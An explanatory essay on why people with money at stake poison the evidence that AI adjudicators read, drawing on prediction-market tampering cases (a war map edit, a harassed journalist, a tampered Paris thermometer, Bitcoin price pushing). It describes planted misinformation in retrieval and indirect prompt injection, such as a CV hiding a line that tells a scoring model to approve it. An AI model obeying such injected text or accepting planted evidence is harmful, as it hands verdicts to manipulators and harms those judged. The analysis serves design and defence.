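# Incentives to poison the evidence that AI adjudicators read

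## Why stakes give people a reason to change what an AI judge reads

An AI adjudicator is an AI model whose reading of evidence decides, or largely decides, a payout, a permission, a ranking or a sanction. Employers use such models to sort job applications, and at least one betting platform uses them to decide who gets paid. Everyone affected by a verdict has a stake in it, meaning what they could gain or lose from the outcome. A large part of a model's appeal as a judge is that it can't take a bribe and has no bets of its own. But its information about a case comes mostly from material that other people write, so people with a stake in the verdict have a reason to change or add to that material to move the verdict, which is called evidence poisoning.

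Prediction markets show the incentive most plainly because the stake there has a price. Traders on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi buy shares in an answer to a question about the world. Each share pays $1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Combined monthly volume on the two sites reached about $24 billion by April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). People and data feeds, not AI models, settle most of these bets, so the tampering cases from these sites are evidence about motive and price but provide little evidence about how easily a false page can mislead a model.

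### From question to payment

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, ran almost the whole chain on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Each question came with written rules and a closing date. A program inserted the question into a fixed search phrase and sent it to a search engine, which returned up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. This step of finding and selecting documents for a model to read is called retrieval. The program then put the sources' titles, addresses, dates and extracted highlights into one file and gave it to three language models. Each answered yes or no, with a confidence score and reasons, and a vote among the three produced the verdict.

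Only the payment was missing. On a live market, the verdict passes through an oracle, the mechanism that reports a real-world outcome to a market or an automatic contract, and the contract then pays holders of the winning shares. Before the verdict becomes final, there is often a challenge window in which anyone can dispute it. Polymarket's main oracle, UMA, keeps this window open for between two hours and two days, according to Kota. If someone disputes a verdict, human holders of UMA's digital token vote on it.

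An interested party can act at several points along this chain, the earliest being the event itself or the instrument that measures it. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris settled according to a single airport sensor's reading, which contradicted every other weather source in the city. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal from the blockchain company Gensyn, reports that one trader won over $21,000 and that the authorities were investigating whether someone had tampered with the sensor. No AI model was involved, but a model told to read that sensor would have reported the same number.

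A party can also target the resolution source, which is the page, dataset or instrument that a betting contract names as deciding its outcome. Changing what the source reports can be much easier than changing the event itself, as an unauthorised edit to a map of the war in Ukraine showed. If the rules name no single source, the model relies on the documents that a search retrieves, and a party can try to get its own page selected without altering any reputable page. If the model reads ten documents, the eleventh has no effect on its decision. The selected text may also contain instructions addressed to the model, which is a separate problem with a different cause.

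The last target is the judge itself. In March 2025, UMA's token holders settled a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes" when no deal existed. Gensyn attributes the result to one holder with more than a quarter of the voting tokens. An AI judge has no tokens to buy up, but someone still chooses the model, writes its prompt and, in some designs, gives it the facts. On Delphi, Gensyn's own betting platform, a model settles every market. The market's creator chooses the model, writes the prompt and, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, keeps a position in the market. Some Delphi markets use a model whose computation anyone can rerun and check, and in those the creator also looks up the data and pastes it into the prompt. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that if the creator enters a wrong oil price, the check will still confirm that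 the model reasoned correctly from it. Traders can compare the price with the source the market lists, which the cryptographic check does not do.

Gensyn bases its case for AI judges on credible neutrality, which means that a judge's answer depends on the truth and the state of the world, and never on who has bet what. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt comes close to this. Gensyn argues that a market could therefore require a very large majority for a human vote to overturn the model's verdict, such as 95% for a model that errs 5% of the time. But the state of the world includes the news and all the other evidence that a poisoner alters, so bets can still affect the verdict by giving people a reason to change what the judge reads. Gensyn lists corrupted sources as an open problem. By its own arithmetic, the 95% rule would also protect a wrong verdict based on poisoned evidence,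 since keeping that verdict in place would take only 5% of the vote.

### Deceiving the model and commanding it

Planted content is false or slanted text that someone publishes so that an adjudicator will find it and treat it as evidence. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that retrieve documents before answering, describes it as declarative misinformation, meaning that it makes a claim rather than giving the model instructions. The model doesn't have to malfunction to be misled, because it draws the conclusion that the pages support. A careful human clerk given the same pages might well draw it too.

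Indirect prompt injection is text placed in a page or document that a model may follow as an instruction instead of reading as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. A human reader would find the line odd and move on. The model may comply, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by enforcing a boundary between instructions and data. David C doubts that language models will ever allow as complete a fix.

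An injected line does not always work, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. Injections are already common, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed thousands of them on live web pages.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes poisoning, which alters the answer to a query, from injection, which alters the task. The distinction matters most for defence. The paper's defence keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, which tends to remove commands about something else. There is little reason to expect it to catch planted falsehoods, because they are designed to be about the question. More generally, a model that ignores every instruction in a document could still accept its false claims, and checking every factual claim could still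 leave a model open to injected instructions, since instructions are not claims.

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes material from some party, its powers should drop to that party's. This is sensible for an assistant reading a stranger's email, but an AI adjudicator cannot fully adopt it, because its job is to let an applicant's document influence a decision that the applicant has no power to make.

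### When tampering pays

Whichever route a tamperer takes, the calculation has the same form. Tampering pays, on average, when

p × G > S + C + q × L

Here p is the chance that the verdict moves in time, G the payout if it does, S the money staked, C the cost of the tampering, q the chance of being penalised and L the size of the penalty. For the verdict to move in time, a planted page has to be in place when the search runs, and the resulting verdict has to survive the challenge window.

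In an invented example, a market is about to settle as "no", and "yes" shares sell for 1 cent. A trader buys 20,000 of them for $200, and they will pay $20,000 if the verdict flips. Tampering costs $2,000 and carries a 20% chance of a $30,000 penalty, an expected $6,000. The total expected cost is $8,200, so the trader breaks even if tampering has a 41% chance of flipping the verdict. If the market halves the position a trader may hold, the shares cost $100 and pay $10,000, but the tampering cost and expected penalty stay the same. The total is then $8,100, and the break-even chance rises to 81%.

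Position limits therefore protect against manipulation better than they appear to, provided that one person cannot hold several accounts. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from markets with strict limits on individual positions. That evidence may not apply to markets without them.

The low price in the example is realistic. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, note that once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing side may trade near zero, and anyone who can force a false settlement redeems them at full value. Traders who bet in good faith can also gain a reason to tamper once they are losing. Suppose the 20,000 shares cost 50 cents each. Someone planning the whole scheme from scratch would need a p of 90% to justify it, but someone who already holds the shares would need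 only 40%, because the $10,000 is already spent.

The formula simplifies by treating p and C as separate, although more money may buy a better chance, and by assuming a tamperer who cares only about averages. It still shows which quantities a designer can change. One is the penalty, which Liu and colleagues study in markets where people vote on disputed outcomes. They require voters to put up money that they lose if they support a false result. If a false settlement could earn $1 million and half the voting weight is enough to force it, voters must commit at least $2 million in total, so that any group able to force the result has at least $1 million to lose. Their proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that reviewers always punish the right people, so q is in effect 100%. Someone who plants a web page has deposited no money, so the penalty is whatever a court or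 platform can impose after identifying them, and q may be small.

Dai and colleagues studied a market in which manipulation became more expensive, though the judge was a price feed rather than an AI model. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract paid out if the price was higher at the end of five minutes than at the start, and holders could trade Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to tip the result. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling on an average price, soon fixed at the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The 921 wallets that the researchers classed as manipulators had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch. They made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect, because the researchers picked those wallets for their earlier profits and some of the winners will just have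 been lucky. But the burst of trading before each close also largely vanished, and the remaining pushes stopped deciding outcomes. Most of the manipulation seems to have ended when it stopped paying.

U.S. law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". If an AI model settles a contract, that standard would presumably have to cover the pages the model reads as well as the event.

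For such a question, p is related to what laboratory studies call the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack produced the verdict the attacker wanted. A study that starts with the planted page already in front of the model will overstate p, since in a live case the page must first get through retrieval. p also depends on the subject. With no attacker present, Kota's best system was right on about 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies, and Kota attributes the weak categories partly to thin or contradictory evidence. One extra page presumably has more influence where there are few others. In The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, Gensyn's chief executive says Delphi is meant for niche markets that the big exchanges would never build. Gensyn argues that obscure markets attract less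 money and so less manipulation, but this considers only G, and a small G won't deter an attacker if C is even smaller.

### Older versions of the problem

The same logic appears in Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the law with school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper models this as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting. A second player, Contestant, knows the rule and may alter the input, but loses points for doing so. Acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change whenever it secures acceptance and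 loses fewer than 2 points. Jury has to choose a rule that stays accurate after Contestant has responded. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a robust answer, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions.

Contestant changes facts about himself, but someone who poisons evidence usually changes the record of something else, so the closer precedent is the courtroom. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, treats the fabrication, destruction and suppression of evidence as one activity, and assumes that a litigant tampers when the expected effect on the outcome outweighs the private cost, including penalties. The payoff condition above follows the same reasoning. In an earlier model by Sanchirico, the cost of producing evidence depended on how the party had actually behaved. Web pages are poor evidence by that standard, because a false one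 costs about as much to write as a true one.

Sanchirico also considers how the number of admissible items affects tampering. A guilty defendant need only destroy one document if liability rests on it, but may have to destroy as many as eleven items if the plaintiff can win with any ten out of twenty. Reading ten pages seems to protect an AI judge in the same way, but only if the pages are independent, because ten articles that repeat one report amount to a single item.

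Uncertainty also protects courts. Long before a trial, nobody knows which piece of evidence will prove decisive, so tampering with any one piece is worth little. Tampering becomes worth more as the trial approaches and the issues narrow, which is when the law begins to punish it directly. A prediction market loses most of this protection on the first day, because its rules name the deciding source in advance to prevent later arguments. Delphi also publishes the model and the exact prompt. Traders need this information to judge whether a bet is fair, but a tamperer can use it to decide what to change.

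## Tampering with the sources that settle prediction markets

No AI model decided the bets in the best-documented cases of tampering on prediction markets. In four of these cases, all on Polymarket, the deciding evidence was a think tank's map, a reporter's account of an explosion, an airport thermometer and a Bitcoin price feed. They show that people will tamper with evidence when money depends on it, sometimes at little expense. A model following the contracts to the letter could have done little better, because most of them named one source and treated it as final.

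### The war map

In November 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Russian forces would capture a particular intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. The platform settles such bets using an interactive map that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, updates daily. On 15 November Russian troops were advancing on the outskirts, and most observers thought it very unlikely that they would take the town by nightfall. Someone at the institute then edited the map to show the intersection in Russian hands. The market resolved as "yes" and Polymarket paid the winners. The edit was gone by the following morning, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when that article appeared.

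Traders had put about $1.3 million into the market, and some reportedly made returns of up to 33,000%. A return that high means buying shares at about a third of a cent each, which turns $100 into roughly $33,000. Few shares were probably on sale at that price, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much anyone made. Still, a small stake would have been enough for someone who knew about the edit in advance.

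The institute issued a statement on 17 November. It called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved", dated it to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time, and said that staff had removed it before the next day's normal work began. The statement did not mention betting. A day later the institute removed a geospatial researcher's name from its daily maps and website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the person. The institute did not answer questions about any internal investigation. The article reports no bet by the researcher, so the motive is only inferred from the timing, which is hard to explain otherwise.

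Accounts differ on when the edit appeared. The first report, 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, says the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. That was 5:48 a.m. in Washington, well before the night the institute named. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) follows the institute and places the edit overnight into 16 November. The accounts would agree if 404 Media's date were one day too early, since 10:48 UTC on the 16th falls at the end of that night and before office hours, but this is a guess.

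The institute said the edit did not affect its mapping "on that or any subsequent day", which is a fair description for its intended readers, since an analyst who opened the map the next morning would have seen nothing wrong. But the market was settled from a single reading of the map, so an error that lasted a few hours was enough to decide it. If the rules had required the capture to remain on the map for another day, this edit would probably have failed, though the payout would have been slower.

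The institute had never agreed to judge bets, and it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps. The market gave the institute no reward for tightening its security, but it gave anyone with editing rights a reason to misuse them. An outsider would have had to break in, while an insider could make the edit with almost no effort and was deterred mainly by the risk of losing a job.

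Some traders suspect an earlier case of tampering. On 29 October, shortly before another market resolved, the institute's map showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk, while two competing maps, Deep State and Liveuamap, showed no such advance. Responsible Statecraft points out that front lines are hard to locate in wartime and that losing bettors tend to allege cheating. A judge who compared maps would have noticed the disagreement over Kupiansk, but also many honest disagreements, and would have needed some way to tell whether this one was due to tampering.

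### The reporter

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported on the paper's liveblog that the missile had hit an open area and injured nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the days of harassment that followed.

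Polymarket had a market on which days Iran would strike Israel. The rules paid "yes" if Iran launched a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil on the listed date, but they excluded intercepted missiles and drones, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage". The bet therefore depended on whether the explosion came from a warhead that had got through ("yes") or from the remains of an interception ("no"), a difference that was trivial to most readers of the liveblog.

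The rules also made "no" the winner if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). The Israeli military's daily report did not mention a missile strike on 10 March, which made Fabian's short post unusually important. The judges were human token holders, who vote on disputed outcomes.

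The first email was polite and could have come from an honest reader. The sender claimed that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their reports, and asked Fabian to do the same. Fabian replied that the footage showed hundreds of kilograms of explosives going off, which a fragment would not normally produce. A second person, calling himself Daniel, wanted the article changed that same night. He complained that another publication was already quoting Fabian, and attached a screenshot from an Indian business site as proof. Anyone who searched for evidence would have found two articles that both relied on Fabian's reporting.

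Someone then doctored a screenshot of the exchange with Daniel so that Fabian appeared to say the army had confirmed an interception and a correction was on its way. The image reached Fabian by email and also appeared in replies to his posts on X, where other users asked him if it was true. The forger was now fabricating evidence of what the reporter believed instead of trying to persuade him, presumably to influence traders and voters.

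An acquaintance of another journalist then admitted betting on the market and offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. Later, a man calling himself Haim wrote that he and others were about to lose $900,000 because of Fabian and would spend at least that much to "finish" him. He gave details of Fabian's family and supposed neighbourhood, counted down the minutes to a series of deadlines, and said Fabian could still end the matter and come away with money. Fabian went to the police and published an account of what had happened.

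He told The Washington Post that he considered giving in, thinking, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter," but concluded that the bettors would come back with more demands. He was confident that a warhead had caused the blast because of its size and because the army had confirmed it to him verbally. But he also said he would not usually follow up on such a minor explosion. Reporters decide how carefully to check a detail by how much it matters to their readers, but people can bet millions of dollars on a detail that matters to almost none of them.

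Reports differ on the amount wagered. Fabian puts the amount wagered on 10 March at more than $14 million. The Post's analysis of trading data found about $200,000 at stake at the end of that day, and another $7 million wagered while the voters argued. The figures probably measure different things. A platform's total for a market usually counts every trade, including resales of the same share, so it can greatly exceed the amount traders stand to lose.

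By the Post's figures, gamblers placed new bets worth 35 times the original stake after the explosion, when the only open question was how people would judge it. One trader stood to win $1.6 million on "yes", and two others about $400,000 each on "no". The dispute process is meant to catch mistakes, but here it also gave gamblers days to increase the amount of money that depended on a single blog post. On 16 March, Polymarket was still taking bets on the 10 March strike. By then "no" shares were much cheaper than "yes" shares, so a correction from Fabian would have been worth more to a new buyer than on the first day.

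### The thermometer

In Paris the suspected target was a measuring instrument rather than a record of events like the map or the liveblog. Polymarket settled its bets on the city's daily high using a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The sensor's readings rose abruptly on two evenings in April 2026, the first time by about 4°C on the 6th. On the 15th, the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it climbed to 21.9°C within twelve minutes while the humidity plunged. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports these readings and roughly $1.4 million in combined bets on the two days' contracts. Each contract drew more than twice the usual volume for a daily Paris temperature contract that month.

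On 15 April one trader turned a $119 bet into a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The shares therefore cost about half a cent each. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager and that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

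Published figures for the winnings run from about $34,000 to over $280,000. The lower one probably refers to a single trader on the first evening. Euronews (2026) reports that a user who bet on more than 21°C on 6 April, when the consensus was 18°C, made almost €30,000, or about $34,000. Adding the $21,398 from 15 April gives roughly $55,000 for the two trades. The $280,000 would have to include many other winners, some of whom may simply have held the right shares when the temperature rose, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as the proceeds of a crime. Euronews also dates the second spike to 19 April, but the station's data show it on the 15th. Polymarket changed its source on the 19th.

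The evidence that someone interfered with the equipment is fairly strong. Météo-France, the national weather service, sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. In a statement quoted by DL News, the service said it based the complaint on sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". The method is unknown, and the suggestions of a hairdryer or a lighter come from traders and weather enthusiasts on internet forums, some of whom were joking. The reported evidence against the winning traders is circumstantial and consists of the size and timing of their bets and one deleted account.

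The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the police cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In the notice, dated 17 July, the regulator said only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". No arrests, charges or other developments appear to have been made public by early December.

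Polymarket does not seem to have caught the anomaly. Forum users noticed it, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies parametric insurance, which pays out automatically when a measurement crosses a set level. He watches the airport station closely because some of his clients hold such policies there. A more obscure sensor might have had nobody watching it. Tampering could also endanger aircraft, a risk that doesn't affect the tamperer's profit. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the data to choose runways and space aircraft, and Hallali told Insurance Journal that a wrong reading could be dangerous.

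### The price feed

In the Bitcoin case, holders of Polymarket's five-minute contracts moved a genuine market price by trading real Bitcoin, and software read that price to settle the contracts, so nobody falsified anything. Dai and colleagues, of Stanford University and Singapore Management University, studied about 16,000 of these contracts over two months.

The contract began trading on 12 February 2026, so the researchers could compare Bitcoin trading before and after its launch. They looked at the last ten seconds of each five-minute period on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Net order flow in those seconds, meaning the imbalance between buying and selling, was about 50% higher after the launch. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of periods when the bet was still close to even, which is when pushing the price has the best chance of changing the result. Within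 ten seconds after the close, the price reversed about a quarter of the late move in these periods and a tenth in the rest. A price move caused by real news should last. But most of the late move did last, so much of the late trading must have had a purpose other than changing the result.

To find likely cases of manipulation, the researchers ranked the periods by the size of the final burst of trading relative to that period's usual flow. They classed the top tenth, about 1,600 periods, as manipulated. A side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but in these periods it lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it.

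The method itself produces part of this gap, because a burst big enough to make the top tenth will often overturn a result whatever the reason for it. The case for deliberate pushing therefore depends more on the change after the launch and on the clustering of bursts overnight and at weekends, when the same amount of money moves the price further. Dai and colleagues reject an innocent explanation, that dealers who had sold the contract were buying Bitcoin to offset their risk. They argue that a dealer would build up such a hedge gradually, and that a bet that is almost decided leaves little risk to hedge.

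Someone betting on Polymarket could manipulate the much larger Bitcoin market on Binance, because they only have to push the price across a threshold for an instant when it is already close. In the median period, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin trading on Binance.

The design of the feed did not prevent this either. Chainlink, the service that supplies the price, has several firms compute averages across many exchanges, then takes the median twice. A push on one exchange can still move the combined price, because traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. Taking a median protects against a single faulty or dishonest source, but here the sources were accurately reporting a price that had really moved.

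The November 2026 version of the paper identifies 821 wallets, out of roughly 243,000, that gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods. It identifies them by their profits and has no direct evidence of intent. Retail traders lost $7.6 million of that, and professional market makers lost the other $0.6 million. In July, Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, reported a much smaller figure from an earlier version of the paper, a net transfer of about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. Heid treats that figure as a different measure from the $8.2 million in gross gains. The later figure of $7.6 million is the better guide to losses in the manipulated periods.

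Dai and colleagues propose two remedies, longer contracts and settlement on an average price. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled by the same rule, yet order flow before their closes rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Ordinary trading has more time over fifteen minutes to move the price away from its starting point, so a push of a given size changes the outcome of fewer bets. Polymarket has settled on an average price since August, and the researchers found no sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole averaging window.

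### How platforms and regulators responded

Polymarket made that change within weeks. The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June, Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, and the company announced averaging on 30 July. Outsiders could do the research because a public blockchain records every Polymarket trade. CME Group's hourly event contracts already settled on an average over the final 30 seconds or the final minute.

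The response in Paris was weaker. From 19 April Polymarket settled the bets with data from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. This replaced a suspect sensor with one that nobody had been accused of touching, but a single site still decided the bets. The contract also still paid on the day's highest temperature, which is easy to corrupt because one false reading above the true peak is enough. A false rise of 5°C lasting half an hour would lift a full day's average by only about 0.1°C. Bettors may find an average less interesting, but the Bitcoin contract suggests that this kind of change protects a market better than switching to another sensor.

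After Fabian's article, Polymarket said that it had "banned the accounts for all involved" and would pass their details to the authorities. Its spokesperson did not answer when *The Times of Israel* asked whether the company could help identify suspects or knew of similar incidents. A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account, and according to ANJ, the sensor case revealed that the Polymarket platforms available to French and European users had no system for verifying customers' identities. The heaviest personal penalty reported in any of the four cases is the loss of one job at the Institute for the Study of War, and the source for that is anonymous.

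On 16 July, France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. The regulator cited the suspected sensor tampering, but the legal ground was the promotion of unlicensed gambling. Polymarket had blocked payments from France at the regulator's request, but users had found ways around it. The company was contesting the ban by late August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

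The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, issued guidance in March 2026 on the exchanges' existing duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that the guidance describes the exchanges as front-line regulators. This makes companies that earn money from listing more contracts responsible for the first check. The arrangement has some logic, because only the exchanges see a contract's wording before anyone has bet on it.

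On 4 December the commission approved a final rule that adds a second test for contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or conduct that is illegal under federal or state law. The commission decides whether such a contract is contrary to the public interest, and exchanges may not list one that is. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the commission will weigh the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging. A review must begin within ten days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

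The commission stressed when it proposed this rule in June that the new test adds to the existing duty, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Of the four Polymarket cases, the bets on Myrnohrad and on Iranian missiles concern war, so on a US exchange they could face both tests. Temperatures and Bitcoin prices are not on the list, so contracts on them would presumably face only the older test. The rule also separates broad sports results from individual actions within a game, where the risk of manipulation is higher. By the same reasoning, a contract that one map editor or one thermometer can decide deserves more suspicion than one that rests on several independent records.

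A separate rule may make culprits easier to find. The commission approved new reporting requirements for event contracts on 23 November, and from 29 January 2027 exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This raises a tamperer's chance of being penalised, which was low in all four cases. The rule would not have identified the trader who won $21,398 on the Paris temperature, because the trader placed that bet on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated.

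## Using language models to settle prediction markets

Most proposals to let language models settle bets start from complaints about human judges. On Polymarket, those judges are the holders of UMA's token, and many of them also bet on the platform. A model would remove that conflict of interest because it has no bets, but it would still have relied on the false map and the suspect thermometer.

### How UMA decides a dispute

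Settlement begins when someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond. In August 2025 UMA introduced a list of approved proposers (UMA, *Managed Proposers*). The first list had 37 accounts, some belonging to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA (The Block, *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). Anyone can still dispute a proposal by depositing their own bond. If nobody does within about two hours, the proposal becomes final.

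Opponents can challenge a proposed resolution twice before the question goes to a vote of token holders, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*. The whole process takes four to six days, according to Polymarket's documentation. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. Voters commit to their choices in secret and reveal them later, and those in the minority lose money. In theory this penalty pushes voters toward the truth, as *Strange Judges* explains. It should work when each voter expects the others to vote honestly. But it rewards agreement with the majority, so a voter who expects the biggest holders to back a false answer does better by backing it too.

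Disputes are rare on Polymarket, but their number is growing quickly. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counts 558 disputed events among the 140,582 that Polymarket had listed by late October 2025, or about 0.4%. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 markets went to arbitration between January and mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025.

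The two sides argue their case on the chat service Discord and post links to supporting evidence. One such argument lasted nine days. Users had bet on whether anyone would say "Donk" in a video from Bucharest, broadcast on 11 April 2026. Nobody heard the word, and "no" looked certain to win until someone noticed that the commentator, nicknamed Dinko, had mispronounced "don't". Marginal Revolution's *Prediction markets paragraphs to ponder* quotes a New York Times account in which dozens of angry bettors accuse a tech entrepreneur of gaming the system. The account also suggests that the commentator may have known about the bet and made the slip on purpose. An AI judge would probably have settled the dispute much faster, but it would still have had to decide whether a mispronounced "don't" counts, and a commentator with a bet could have influenced it in the same way.

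Before this case, bettors had accused two people of using multiple Discord and Polymarket accounts to sway opinion. Both denied it to DL News and said that other groups were coordinating to influence outcomes.

A Polymarket dispute over Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, was about which evidence voters should accept. Traders bet on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May, and a later filing confirmed that it had. On 1 June Polymarket added a note that confirmation from outside the market's time frame did not count. Voters chose "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A model would presumably have answered "yes" if told to establish what happened and "no" if told to apply the note, so in a case like this whoever writes the instructions has more influence on the verdict than the judge.

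### Voters with bets of their own

In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of blockchain data on UMA's votes. According to Chepkova's summary, the newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. That alone proves little, since people who follow prediction markets are the most likely to hold the token. More seriously, in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets also held more than half the voting power in most disputes. Gensyn, citing the same investigation, adds that the nine largest wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in. Their owners may be deciding the outcomes, or they may just be good at predicting the majority, which the penalty encourages.

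Barron's (2026) found that the overlap was much more common. In 36 of 50 randomly sampled markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months, at least one voter had an active bet. The two newspapers may have covered different sets of disputes or linked wallets to accounts differently.

In all 36 markets, those voters voted the way they had bet. This does not by itself show that the bets influenced their votes, because someone who honestly believes the answer is "no" will bet on "no" and vote for it too. A better test would be to compare how voters with and without bets voted in disputes where later evidence proved the winning side wrong.

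One prominent voter, known as Scout, defended voting on his own bets after a UMA group expelled him over allegations of manipulation, telling The Wall Street Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because few people will study an obscure question closely unless they have money on it. The same conflict exists outside crypto. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a company has defaulted, which determines whether credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, pay out. These committees have faced similar criticism.

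In July a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth is open to manipulation, according to Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026).

### Fixing the judge before betting starts

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed an alternative in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (a16z crypto, January 2026). Whoever creates a market would specify the exact version of the model that will settle it and the exact prompt it will receive. A cryptographic record on a blockchain would stop anyone from changing either. Traders could read all the rules, including which sources the model may consult, before deciding whether to trade. After the event, the model's answer to the prompt would decide the payout. Hall is an interested party because he works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z, whose crypto arm has invested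 in Gensyn.

Hall's main argument is that a model has no stake in the result and cannot take a bribe. Fixing the rules in advance would also prevent changes during trading. For instance, Polymarket could not have added its note to the Strategy market unless the original prompt had allowed for one. People would still choose the models and review obvious mistakes, but they would do this by setting general rules instead of deciding each case. Hall accepts that models will sometimes misread articles or invent facts, but argues that a judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", since traders can allow for tendencies they know about.

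He also accepts that someone could plant stories in the sources the prompt names. He expects this to be expensive with major outlets but perhaps feasible with smaller ones, and recommends prompts that draw on many sources. Elsewhere in the essay he says that corrupting a model's sources is costlier and less certain to work than bribing an oracle or editing a map. But the war map was itself a source, and a weak source is just as easy to alter when a model reads it.

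Publishing the model and prompt also helps manipulators. Traders can run the model before betting to see how it handles borderline cases, but a manipulator can use the same access to test whether a false page would make it give the wrong answer before paying for anything. Human voters cannot be tested this way. The test is imperfect when a model does its own searching, because nobody knows exactly which pages it will find when it settles the market. It is most reliable with the kind of model that Gensyn offers for verification, which gives identical output for identical input on any machine.

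Keeping the prompt secret would not prevent manipulation, because whoever writes it could trade on it or sell it, and everyone else would be betting on rules they couldn't read. A market could instead publish a long list of models and sources and choose from it at random after trading closes. Traders would still know all the rules, and a manipulator would have to prepare for many possible judges.

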